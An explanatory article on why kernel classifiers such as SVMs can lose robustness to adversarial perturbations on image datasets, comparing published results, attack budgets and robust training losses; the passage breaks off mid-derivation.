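# Why kernel classifiers can fail completely under adversarial attack on image data, even with robust training

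## What kernel classifiers are and how their robustness is measured

A kernel classifier is a machine-learning method that labels a new input by comparing it with labeled training examples. It measures how similar the input is to each example, multiplies each similarity by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and uses the total to choose the label. The best-known kernel classifier is the support vector machine.

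Kernel classifiers can classify ordinary images accurately but do no better than guessing when an attacker slightly alters each image, sometimes even after training designed to prevent this. The failure does not occur in every setting. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found kernel classifiers non-robust in much the same way as neural networks, while Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found well-tuned ones more robust than ordinarily trained networks on several simple image sets.

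### Kernels, feature space and the score

A kernel is a function K(x, z) that returns a number for the similarity of two inputs. As Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola explain in *Kernel methods in machine learning* (2008), K(x, z) must equal the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(z) for some map Φ from inputs to vectors. The space containing these vectors is called the feature space. It may have infinitely many dimensions, which isn't a problem because the algorithms need only the values of K, not the vectors themselves.

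The score that a kernel classifier gives to an input x is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training examples and the αᵢ their weights (support vector machines usually add a constant b). With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) is the prediction. With ten classes there is typically one score per class, and the highest wins. In feature space this rule is linear, so the boundary between two classes is a flat hyperplane. Back among the images, the same boundary can bend and fold a great deal.

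The function norm ‖f‖ is the length of the classifier's weight vector in feature space, and its square is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scores of two images differ by at most ‖f‖ times the distance between the images in feature space. A small norm therefore limits how fast the score can change. Whether this limit is enough to prevent an attack from changing the predicted class depends on how far the score starts from zero.

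Training looks for a function that fits the labels and has a small norm. The space of possible functions can be infinite-dimensional, but the representer theorem makes the search feasible. If the objective is any loss on the scores of the training examples, plus a penalty that grows with the norm, then the best function is always a weighted sum of similarities to those examples. With n training images, training only has to find n numbers per class. The theorem as stated does not cover a loss that also depends on the scores at points around each training example.

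Most of the image experiments use a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel. The Gaussian kernel, also called the RBF kernel, is exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), where ‖x − z‖ is the Euclidean distance between two images, each treated as a list of pixel values. The Laplacian kernel, in the version that Yadav and colleagues use, is exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), which does not square the distance. Both kernels equal 1 when the images are identical and fall towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

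The kernel width is the distance within which two images still count as similar. For the Gaussian kernel, Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, set it at √(2/γ), where similarity has dropped to about 0.135. The width is therefore 10 when γ = 0.02 and 1 when γ = 2. For comparison, two 28 × 28 greyscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be at most 28 apart. Some papers instead write the Gaussian kernel with a length scale σ, where γ = 1/(2σ²), which makes the width 2σ.

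With equal σ, the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels give the same similarity at a distance of 2σ. At 0.5σ, the Gaussian similarity is 0.88 and the Laplacian is 0.61. At 4σ, the Gaussian has fallen to 0.0003, while the Laplacian is 0.018. The Laplacian kernel therefore has a sharper peak and a longer tail than the Gaussian.

### Three losses

The three standard kernel classifiers use the same formula for f but differ in the loss used to set its weights. The quantity m = y·f(x), the score multiplied by the true label, is positive when the prediction is correct and large when it is also confident.

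| Classifier | Loss | m = 2 | m = 0.5 | m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | hinge: max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Kernel logistic regression | logistic: log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1.31 |
| Kernel ridge regression | square: (1 − m)² | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

The hinge loss is zero once m reaches 1. Training images well on the right side of the boundary therefore get a weight of exactly zero and drop out of the sum, and the ones that remain are the support vectors. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so raising m always lowers it slightly. The square loss also penalises values of m above 1, so it is larger at m = 2 than at m = 0.5. People use it anyway because it makes training easy. The weights α come from solving a single system of linear equations, (K + λI)α = Y, where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training images, Y holds the labels, and λ sets how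 strongly a large norm is penalised.

None of these losses includes adversarial perturbations, so any robustness in a classifier trained this way is a by-product of the kernel, the penalty and the data.

### Image sets, budgets and the two accuracies

Six image sets recur in the experiments. Each has ten classes.

| Image set | Content | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 784 (28 × 28) |
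| QMNIST | a reconstruction of MNIST that recovers its lost test digits | 784 |
| KMNIST | handwritten characters from classical Japanese texts | 784 |
| FashionMNIST | greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags | 784 |
| SVHN | colour photographs of house-number digits | 3,072 (32 × 32 × 3) |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 3,072 |

A perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker may change an image. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps on the usual 256-level scale. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels or spread it across many.

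The two kinds of budget are not interchangeable, and how they compare depends on the size of the image. Changing each of an image's d values by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of ε√d. For ε = 8/255, this distance is 0.88 for a 28 × 28 greyscale image and 1.74 for a 32 × 32 colour image.

Budgets can also be too large to be informative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so failure at that budget doesn't show that a classifier is weak.

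Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation within the budget ε. Leaving an image unchanged counts as a permitted perturbation, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts: images the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation, and images it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is the share of images in the second group.

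Researchers can't test every perturbation of a 784-dimensional image, so they run an attack and measure the fraction of images the classifier still labels correctly. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so this fraction is an upper estimate of the true robust accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent on a Gaussian kernel

An attacker who knows the classifier can use its gradient, the list of how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, worked this out for support vector machines and tried it on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. For a Gaussian kernel the gradient is

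∇f(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ (x − xᵢ) K(x, xᵢ)

Each training image contributes one arrow to this sum. The arrow points from x towards xᵢ if the image's weight is positive, because moving closer raises the score, and away from xᵢ if the weight is negative. Its length is proportional to the distance between x and xᵢ times their similarity, so it is zero when x equals xᵢ, greatest at a distance of half the kernel width, and close to zero far away.

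Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, uses the gradient as follows, for an image x with label y of +1 or −1:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of f at the current point.
3. Take a small step that lowers y·f. Under an ℓ∞ budget this means changing every pixel by the same fixed amount, in the direction −y·sign(∇f). Under an ℓ2 budget it means a step of fixed length along the gradient or against it.
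4. Project back. Clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, or (for ℓ2) shrink the total change to length ε. Clip pixel values to the valid range as well.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, for a total of 0.4, which exceeds the budget of 0.3. Yadav and colleagues took 100 steps of ε/10. A cruder attack takes a single step of size ε, x − yε·sign(∇f). Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) derived this attack in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* for the kernel classifiers that very wide neural networks become.

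Attackers usually describe step 3 as increasing the loss, so the choice of loss matters. With the square loss, when m is above 1, making the classifier more confident in the correct answer also increases the loss, which doesn't help the attacker. The attacks in both kernel studies use the cross-entropy loss, the general form of the logistic loss, even when the classifier was trained with the square loss.

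A toy example of the procedure uses two training "images" of two pixels each. The first is (0, 0) with weight +1, the second is (1, 1) with weight −1, and γ = 1. (Kernel ridge regression with λ ≈ 0.135 gives these weights.) The test image is (0.4, 0.3), and its true label is +1.

Its squared distances to the first and second training points are 0.25 and 0.85, so the similarities are 0.779 and 0.427. The score is 0.779 − 0.427 = 0.351, which is positive, so the classification is correct. The gradient of the score is (−1.14, −1.07), so raising either pixel lowers the score, and the attack raises both.

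With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 and steps of 0.1, the first step moves the image to (0.5, 0.4), where the score is 0.120. The second moves it to (0.6, 0.5), where the score is −0.120 and the predicted class changes. A third step would reach (0.7, 0.6), outside the budget, and the projection would return the image to (0.6, 0.5). With a budget of 0.1, the attack would not have got past (0.5, 0.4), and the image would have counted as robust.

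In this example, we can check that the attack didn't miss a successful perturbation. The boundary is the line of points equally far from both training points, where the two pixel values add up to 1. The test image's values add up to 0.7, so crossing the boundary requires raising the sum by just over 0.3, or just over 0.15 per pixel. With thousands of training images and 784 pixels, the boundary is no longer a simple line we can use for this check.

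If γ is raised to 100 and everything else stays the same, the boundary doesn't move, and the image is just as easy to push across it. But the gradient shrinks by a factor of about a billion, because both similarities are now almost zero. On real images the distances are larger, so the gradient is even smaller. An attack that relies on the gradient can then stall and make a vulnerable classifier look robust, which is known as gradient masking.

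### Trivial accuracy and its two forms

A classifier that gives every image the same label has learned nothing, but no perturbation changes its output. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy at any perturbation budget. This accuracy is at most the share of images in the most common class, which is called the trivial accuracy. The trivial accuracy is 10% for ten balanced classes, 50% for two, and 70% if 70% of the images belong to one class.

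SVHN has classes of unequal size, so its trivial accuracy is above 10% unless experimenters balance the classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) does this by keeping 4,600 training images of each digit.

Robust accuracy can end up at or below the trivial level in two ways. One is collapse, where training produces a constant classifier. In a kernel classifier, that would mean weights so small that the constant b decides every prediction. The documented cases here come from neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST against PGD and got classifiers that always predicted one fixed class, although the same networks learned the digits well under ordinary training. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) reports the same for its three smallest MNIST networks,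 which had reached 95% or more when trained without an attacker.

Large networks are also at risk. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) reports that a large network collapsed on SVHN at every ℓ2 budget tested from 0.5 upwards. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because many SVHN images lie only about 1.0 away from an altered version that belongs to another class, so a budget of 0.5 reaches the halfway point and the label of a perturbed image becomes ambiguous.

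In the other kind of failure, clean accuracy stays high. The classifier has learned the task, but its decision boundary is so close to the images that a small perturbation moves them across it. Robust accuracy may then fall to near chance, for instance when the attack succeeds on every image of one class and none of the other, or it may fall to zero. One ordinarily trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% after a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3, which is worse than giving the same answer for every image.

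Zhang and colleagues built a small problem that contains both forms. Inputs are points on the line from 0 to 1, which is cut into segments of length ε whose labels alternate between −1 and +1. A classifier that matches the segment labels has 100% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 0% because every point is within ε of a segment with the opposite label. A constant classifier gets 50% on both measures. No classifier has higher robust accuracy, so a training method that optimizes only robust accuracy should collapse to a constant classifier on this problem.

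A robust accuracy of 10% on ten balanced classes is therefore ambiguous without the clean accuracy. If the clean accuracy is also 10%, the classifier is most likely constant, and the next thing to check is the training, including the loss, the budget and the model's capacity. A clean accuracy of 98% rules out a constant classifier and suggests that the problem is where the decision boundary lies relative to the images. Varying the budget ε gives a second check, because a constant classifier has the same accuracy at every ε, while the robust accuracy of an accurate but fragile one rises as ε shrinks.

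## How kernel classifiers score under attack

In his MIT thesis on simple classifiers and simple data, Wang found that kernel classifiers are non-robust in much the same way as neural networks. He studied support vector machines (SVMs) with a linear or a Gaussian kernel, and suggested that understanding kernel classifiers better might help explain adversarial examples in general. He also found theoretical evidence that clean accuracy and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned, so picking the classifier with the best clean accuracy won't reliably pick a robust one. He concluded that achieving robustness requires either choosing a suitable family of models or training for robust accuracy directly.

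Similar evidence appeared earlier in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), which studies SVMs with linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels on two-class image tasks. In one experiment, every classifier except the linear one reached about 85% accuracy, and all of them handled random noise well. But an adversary could fool them with changes far smaller than 0.39, the paper's estimate of the distance between the two classes, so the paper calls them all non-robust. Flexible kernels were still more accurate and harder to fool than rigid ones.

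Wu, Hu and Gu (2021) got more encouraging results. In *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, they reported that a kernel SVM with robust training withstood various attacks. Yadav and colleagues have since published a much larger set of measurements, mostly on kernel classifiers without robust training.

### What the 2026 study compared

The main experiments use all ten classes of FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. Yadav and colleagues trained kernel SVMs, kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, each with a Gaussian and a Laplacian kernel. They also trained two related methods: recursive feature machines, which adapt the kernel to the data, and random feature classifiers, which replace the kernel with many randomly chosen features to save computation.

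The researchers compared the kernel classifiers with fully connected networks and two convolutional networks, the small LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. They also trained a fully connected network, a LeNet and a Gaussian logistic regression against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on FashionMNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST and 24/255 on QMNIST.

For each type of ordinarily trained classifier, the researchers kept the version with the highest clean accuracy on held-out validation images. They tried eight length scales σ from 0.05 to 6 and five values of the penalty λ for ridge regression, the same length scales and seven penalties for SVMs, and four length scales and five learning rates for logistic regression. They also searched over the width, depth and training settings of the fully connected networks, but used standard settings for LeNet and WideResNet. Because they did not choose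 the length scales of the ordinarily trained kernel classifiers for robustness, the results for those classifiers are more convincing than they would be after a search for the best robust accuracy. For the robustly trained ten-class logistic regression, however, they chose the length scale partly for robustness.

Each classifier was then attacked with PGD and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the attack. The reported robust accuracy is the lower of the two results. Attack budgets ranged from 0.1/255 to 55/255 for ℓ∞ and from 0.5 to 6 for ℓ2.

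### FashionMNIST

The table gives the percentage of FashionMNIST test images that each classifier got right under PGD at selected ℓ∞ budgets. None of these classifiers had robust training.

| Budget | Gaussian SVM | Laplacian SVM | Laplacian logistic regression | LeNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 89.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 93.6 |
| 1/255 | 86.3 | 88.4 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 77.6 |
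| 4/255 | 73.2 | 82.2 | 81.4 | 55.7 | 13.5 |
| 8/255 | 50.7 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 26.9 | 0.02 |
| 12/255 | 32.5 | 55.2 | 63.7 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 20/255 | 8.3 | 34.8 | 48.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 40/255 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 30.6 | 0 | 0 |

On clean images, the five classifiers score within about five points of each other. Under attack at 4/255, their scores spread over nearly 70 points, and all three kernel classifiers score well above both networks.

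The Gaussian SVM loses only three points of accuracy at an attack strength of 1/255, but it classifies about half the images correctly at 8/255 and fewer than one in ten at 20/255. At 40/255 it fails completely, classifying one image in ten thousand correctly, even though Yadav and colleagues count it among the robust classifiers.

Changing the kernel from Gaussian to Laplacian adds 18 points of accuracy at an attack budget of 8/255 and 26 points at 20/255, with the same hinge loss and almost the same clean accuracy. The kernel isn't quite the only difference, because each SVM has its own tuned length scale and penalty. Also changing the loss from hinge to logistic helps most at large budgets, and Laplacian logistic regression still has 26% accuracy at 55/255.

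WideResNet is included to test whether the kernels beat LeNet only because LeNet is small and old. The larger network has better clean accuracy but gets worse faster under attack, so size alone evidently doesn't close the gap on FashionMNIST.

A classifier that approximates a Gaussian kernel with few random features may also be more fragile than one that uses the exact kernel. With 50,000 random features and a logistic-type loss, a Gaussian random feature classifier scored 89.7% on clean FashionMNIST images, 42.9% under attack at 8/255 and 6.9% at 20/255. It was less robust with fewer features.

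### KMNIST and QMNIST

The picture for handwritten characters is less flattering to kernels. These are the corresponding KMNIST figures, with Laplacian ridge regression in place of logistic regression:

| Budget | Gaussian SVM | Laplacian SVM | Laplacian ridge regression | LeNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 93.1 | 90.5 | 92.6 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| 8/255 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 95.0 |
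| 12/255 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 82.5 | 80.2 | 84.2 |
| 20/255 | 49.5 | 60.4 | 69.5 | 57.6 | 30.7 |
| 32/255 | 13.7 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, an ordinarily trained WideResNet scores more than eight points higher than the best of these kernel classifiers. It is still ahead at 12/255, but by 20/255 it scores the lowest. The trained classifiers and test images are the same throughout, so which classifier is more robust depends on the perturbation size.

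LeNet also beats the Gaussian SVM at every budget tested up to 40/255. Its higher accuracy on clean images explains only part of this, because the lead grows from 2.4 points with no attack to 8 points at 20/255. Yadav and colleagues write that both kinds of kernel SVM outperform LeNet on the ten-class problems. Their tables support this for FashionMNIST, and for the Laplacian SVM on KMNIST from 20/255 up, but not for the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST.

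QMNIST shows the same crossover. At 12/255, WideResNet is slightly ahead of Laplacian ridge regression, with 96.7% against 95.1%. At 20/255, ridge regression leads with 89.6%, followed by LeNet with 79.7% and WideResNet with 75.9%. At 32/255, ridge regression has 61.8% and WideResNet has 1.7%.

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the dataset. With perturbations of up to 8/255, WideResNet correctly classifies 95% of KMNIST images but 0.02% of FashionMNIST images, though both datasets consist of 28 × 28 greyscale images in ten classes. No change of kernel or loss in these tables affects accuracy as much.

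Yadav and colleagues also split each dataset into its 45 two-class problems, one for every pair of classes. Kernel classifiers were more robust in a majority of them as the attack budget grew. The largest gap they single out is on FashionMNIST's T-shirts against bags at 20/255, where Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points more accurate than the fully connected network. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the network must have scored below 30%, which is lower than a classifier would score by labeling every image a bag.

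### Logistic regression against robustly trained networks

Most surprisingly, Yadav and colleagues report that Gaussian logistic regression keeps 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255 without any robust training. The robustly trained LeNet keeps 28.0%, and the robustly trained fully connected network keeps 20.1%.

This win over robust training has two caveats. First, the networks were trained against a budget of 16/255 but tested against one 2.5 times as large. The study concludes that kernel classifiers with a logistic loss are the best models at high budgets, so the ranking at the training budget itself is less clear. Second, logistic regression loses some clean accuracy. On FashionMNIST, the Gaussian version scores 87.0% without an attack, compared with 89.6% for the Gaussian SVM, although at 8/255 it leads by 72.3% to 50.7%.

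Both classifiers use a Gaussian kernel, so an advantage that size must come from the loss, the tuning, or how well the attack works on each classifier. The loss and the tuning changed together. Logistic regression had a shorter list of length scales and a learning rate to tune instead of a penalty. On the Gaussian logistic regressions tested, on FashionMNIST and QMNIST, an attack that doesn't use the classifier's gradient did no better than PGD. That is some reassurance, but a stronger attack could still exist.

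In the text, Yadav and colleagues report 16.2% robust accuracy for the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, but their table of PGD results lists 3.89%. If both refer to the same classifier, the lower figure is the right one to use, because accuracy under an attack is an upper estimate of robust accuracy and the study's stated rule is to report the lower result. The ranking is the same with either figure. They also report 12.5% in the text for Gaussian ridge regression at this budget, which matches the 12.49% listed in another table for Laplacian logistic regression. That might be a coincidence or a misread column.

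Laplacian logistic regression scores 12.49% on KMNIST, about 60 points below the Gaussian version, so the logistic loss can't be enough on its own to produce the Gaussian version's high score. The Laplacian kernel made the SVMs more robust but goes with a much lower score in logistic regression, so neither kernel does better in both comparisons.

The claim for ℓ2 attacks is more modest. Laplacian ridge regression performed about as well as a fully connected network and a LeNet, both trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1. Yadav and colleagues say this parity doesn't hold for every image set and training budget.

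Robust training improved the kernel classifiers further. Gaussian logistic regression with robust training scored 88.4% on clean KMNIST images, 86.3% at 8/255 and 82.4% at 20/255. It lost six points between clean images and 20/255, compared with 44 for the Gaussian SVM. Training took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary logistic regression and 12 minutes for a robustly trained LeNet.

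### Distances for individual images

Robust accuracy counts the images a classifier still gets right under attack at one chosen budget. It doesn't measure how close those images are to being misclassified, and a classifier with better clean accuracy starts with more correctly classified images that an attack can flip. Yadav and colleagues therefore also estimated the smallest ℓ∞ change to each image that would make each classifier misclassify it.

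Bisection estimates the distance from an image to a classifier's decision boundary. The first attack uses some budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the image. If the attack works, the next one uses a smaller budget, and if it fails, a larger one, each time halving the range that could contain the distance. For the same image, the distance for logistic regression was then divided by the distance for another classifier. A ratio of 2 means that the attacker has to change the image twice as much to fool logistic regression as to fool the other classifier.

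They did this for 388 images from FashionMNIST, 423 from KMNIST and 479 from QMNIST. The FashionMNIST sample included only images that every classifier labeled correctly before the attack, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain that result.

In all three image sets, fooling ordinary logistic regression on the median image took a larger change than fooling either robustly trained network. On KMNIST, the change was nearly twice as large. Robust training made logistic regression even harder to fool. Laplacian ridge regression was harder to fool than the ordinary fully connected network for most images.

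So the higher scores don't come only from a convenient choice of budget, at least for logistic regression. But a median doesn't show how vulnerable the least protected images are, and an attacker with a small budget would succeed on those first.

These distances share the main weakness of the accuracies. Each is an upper estimate, because the attack may have missed a smaller change that works. If the attack is worse at finding such changes for kernel classifiers than for networks, the ratio is too high. Yadav and colleagues raise this possibility because their main attacks were developed for networks, but they consider it unlikely. They expect kernel classifiers to have a smooth loss surface, on which following the gradient should work well.

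Verification methods can prove that a classifier is robust on an image by calculating a range that is sure to contain its score for every permitted change to that image. If the whole range is on the correct side of zero, no attack within the budget can succeed, known or unknown. But the range may be too wide to show whether the image is robust or fragile. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) notes that the existing method often does poorly on SVMs with nonlinear kernels, and proposes one meant to do better on them. Lower bounds for the classifiers in the 2026 comparison would show how much of their measured robustness is certain.

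### Colour photographs

The evidence from CIFAR-10 is limited because Yadav and colleagues tested only five two-class problems, not the full ten-class one: airplane against frog, airplane against horse, automobile against cat, deer against truck, and dog against ship. In four of the five, kernel classifiers beat fully connected networks, by up to about four points. LeNet, a convolutional network, was about as robust as the kernels under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. This doesn't fit the study's summary that kernels are consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

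The researchers describe the five pairs as randomly chosen, but every one matches an animal with a vehicle. Of the 45 possible pairs in CIFAR-10, 21 consist of two animals or two vehicles. Cat against dog is presumably harder than dog against ship, and the sample includes no pairs of that kind. A four-point advantage on five fairly easy pairs is weak support for any claim about photographs in general.

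On SVHN, the other set of colour photographs, the results depend heavily on whether the kernel adapts to the data. The study also includes a few tests on tables of numerical data. In one of these, on Adult, a standard data set for predicting income, the fully connected network was clearly more accurate and more robust than the kernels. Yadav and colleagues can't yet explain this result.

The researchers openly say that they chose simpler image sets, on which kernels can compete with networks. Their comparison is fair for those sets, but it can't show how kernel classifiers perform on the kind of images where robustness has been hardest to achieve.

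### Why a claim of failure needs a budget

The trivial accuracy on FashionMNIST and KMNIST is 10%. All the SVMs in these tables and both convolutional networks fall to this level as the attack budget grows, but at different budgets.

On FashionMNIST, WideResNet's accuracy drops below 10% at an attack budget between 4/255 and 6/255, and LeNet's between 8/255 and 12/255. The Gaussian SVM drops below 10% between 12/255 and 20/255, and the Laplacian SVM between 32/255 and 40/255. Laplacian logistic regression stays at or above 10% up to 55/255, the largest budget in the study. On KMNIST, the Gaussian SVM drops below 10% between 32/255 and 40/255, about twice the budget on FashionMNIST.

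The claim that Gaussian SVMs have trivial robust accuracy on image data is therefore testable only if it specifies an attack budget and an image set. It is true at 40/255 for both FashionMNIST and KMNIST, true at 20/255 only for FashionMNIST, and false at 12/255 for both.

Different image sets have different customary budgets, which makes this worse. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, which is about 77/255 and larger than any budget in the 2026 study. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so accuracy at 0.3 can't exceed accuracy at 55/255. For the four SVMs (two kernels, on FashionMNIST and KMNIST), accuracy at 55/255 was between 0% and 0.91%. A researcher who applied the customary MNIST budget to these sets would therefore find that every SVM fails completely, while one who used 8/255, the customary budget for CIFAR-10, would find that the same SVMs classify between 51%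 and 83% of the images correctly.

The 2015 paper uses another standard, which compares the size of a change that fools the classifier with the distance between the classes. A classifier could fail that standard and still do well against changes of up to 4/255.

### How both findings could be true

Yadav and colleagues describe Wang's thesis as the closest earlier work to their own. They respond that classifiers with a Laplacian kernel, or with a properly tuned Gaussian kernel, are robust. They don't report rerunning Wang's classifiers under their own conditions, so any explanation of why the two studies disagree, including the one that follows, is inference.

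The choice of kernel probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Wang's SVMs had linear and Gaussian kernels. The 2026 study has no linear kernel, and its best SVM results on FashionMNIST are for the Laplacian. The studies disagree least about the Gaussian SVM, the only classifier they both examined. It is the least robust of the kernel classifiers in the FashionMNIST table and does worse than LeNet on KMNIST, where "non-robust in ways similar to neural networks" would be a reasonable description of its curve.

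The attack budget alone could explain the remaining difference in results. The Gaussian SVM keeps 82% accuracy on FashionMNIST and 91% on KMNIST at 2/255, but almost none on either at 40/255. Two people could test the same classifier at those two budgets and correctly report opposite conclusions about its robustness.

The effect of tuning is harder to judge. Kernel width affects robustness, and in the 2026 study shorter length scales generally made Laplacian classifiers more robust, but the pattern for Gaussian classifiers was less regular. A different list of candidate widths, or a different rule for choosing among them, could plausibly have given Wang a more fragile SVM. The comparison between the two studies doesn't test this, and it doesn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the choice of images. In the 2026 tables, changing the images can move a single type of classifier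 from 95% to nearly zero.

Theory and these results may conflict less than they seem to. Wang expected clean and robust accuracy to be misaligned, and on FashionMNIST they are. WideResNet has the best clean accuracy and the worst robust accuracy at 8/255, and LeNet has the second-best clean accuracy and the second-worst robust accuracy. Among the ordinarily trained kernel classifiers with reported PGD scores, the two logistic regressions have the lowest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. KMNIST doesn't fit this pattern at 8/255, where WideResNet is the most accurate classifier in the table both with and without an attack. The misalignment appears there only once the attack budget reaches 20/255. Wang also named a good choice of model family as one of two routes to a robust classifier, and Yadav and colleagues later recommended roughly the same thing.

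## Robust losses that perturb the feature space

Wang's other route to a robust classifier was to train for robust accuracy directly. With the hinge loss, this means choosing the f that minimizes the average, over all training images, of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of max(0, 1 − y·f(x + δ))

where δ is the attacker's change to the image and r is the greatest Euclidean length it may have. The inner maximum is the hard part. The score of a Gaussian kernel classifier can rise and fall many times as the image changes, so there is no simple formula for its lowest value within the budget, and an attack such as PGD may settle on a point that isn't the lowest.

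In feature space, though, the score is linear, and the lowest value of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula. Several methods therefore train against an attacker who moves the image's feature vector rather than the image. This makes training much easier, but the imagined attacker is stronger than the real one, sometimes so much so that the best defence is a constant classifier.

### From a changed image to a ball

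The link between the two kinds of attacker comes from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. For a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between the feature vectors of an image and its changed version is

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖² = K(x, x) + K(x + δ, x + δ) − 2K(x, x + δ) = 2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²)

because the similarity of any image to itself is 1. The distance grows with the length of δ, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of r can move the feature vector by at most ρ, where

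ρ² = 2 − 2exp(−γr²)

All permitted versions of the image therefore lie in a ball of radius ρ around Φ(x). Now suppose the attacker may choose any point Φ(x) + d in that ball. The score there is f(x) + ⟨f, d⟩, and the attacker does most damage by moving straight against the classifier's weight vector, which lowers y·f by ρ‖f‖. The worst-case hinge loss is then

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ρ‖f‖)

This loss is convex in f and needs no search for an attack. It also guarantees that if y·f(x) is greater than ρ‖f‖, no permitted change to the image can alter the predicted class.

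For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, r is the Euclidean length of the largest permitted change, ε√d. Replacing the ℓ∞ budget with a Euclidean budget of r already makes the attacker stronger. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, r is 8.4, which is enough to turn 70 pixels from black to white, whereas the real attacker can't change any pixel by more than 0.3.

The table gives ρ for 28 × 28 images and two values of γ. A common default for γ is 1 / (number of pixels × variance of the pixel values), which is about 0.013 on MNIST. The other value, 0.5, corresponds to a length scale σ of 1.

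| ℓ∞ budget | r | ρ for γ = 0.013 | ρ for γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 8/255 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 16/255 | 1.76 | 0.28 | 1.25 |
| 40/255 | 4.39 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 8.40 | 1.10 | 1.41 |

No two images can be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart in this feature space. At the two largest budgets with γ = 0.5, the radius is almost equal to this limit, so the feature vector of every possible image lies inside the ball or just outside it.

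### One budget for all images, or one for each

Xu and colleagues mainly considered a weaker attacker with a single budget for the whole training set. The attacker may move every feature vector, but the total length of the moves can't exceed c. They proved that training against this attacker amounts to minimizing c‖f‖ plus the sum of the ordinary hinge losses, which is a variant of the standard support vector machine. The proof requires training classes that the kernel can't separate perfectly. A Gaussian kernel always separates them, so with that kernel c‖f‖ is only an upper limit on the loss the attacker can add.

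They also considered an attacker who can make the largest move on every example at once, and called the resulting classifiers overly conservative. That judgment makes sense for noise, which is unlikely to push every example in the worst direction, but less sense for a test-time attacker, because attacking one image doesn't limit the attack on another. Later robust training methods therefore let each image move within its own ball, which puts ρ‖f‖ inside each hinge loss.

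Yadav and colleagues write that Wang's thesis and the adv-SVM method of Wu and colleagues both use this bound to train in feature space, and that the bound is often over-conservative. Yadav and colleagues penalise the gradient of the score instead. So when a robustly trained kernel classifier fails, the loss is one of the first things to check.

### When the best classifier is a constant

How large can ρ be before training collapses? The papers on these methods don't give the following answer, but it takes only a few lines to derive. Take two classes of equal size, with n training images in all, and define

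v = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ Φ(xᵢ)

Since max(0, z) is never less than z, the average robust hinge loss is at least

1 − ⟨f, v⟩ + ρ‖f‖ ≥ 1 + (ρ − ‖v‖)‖f‖

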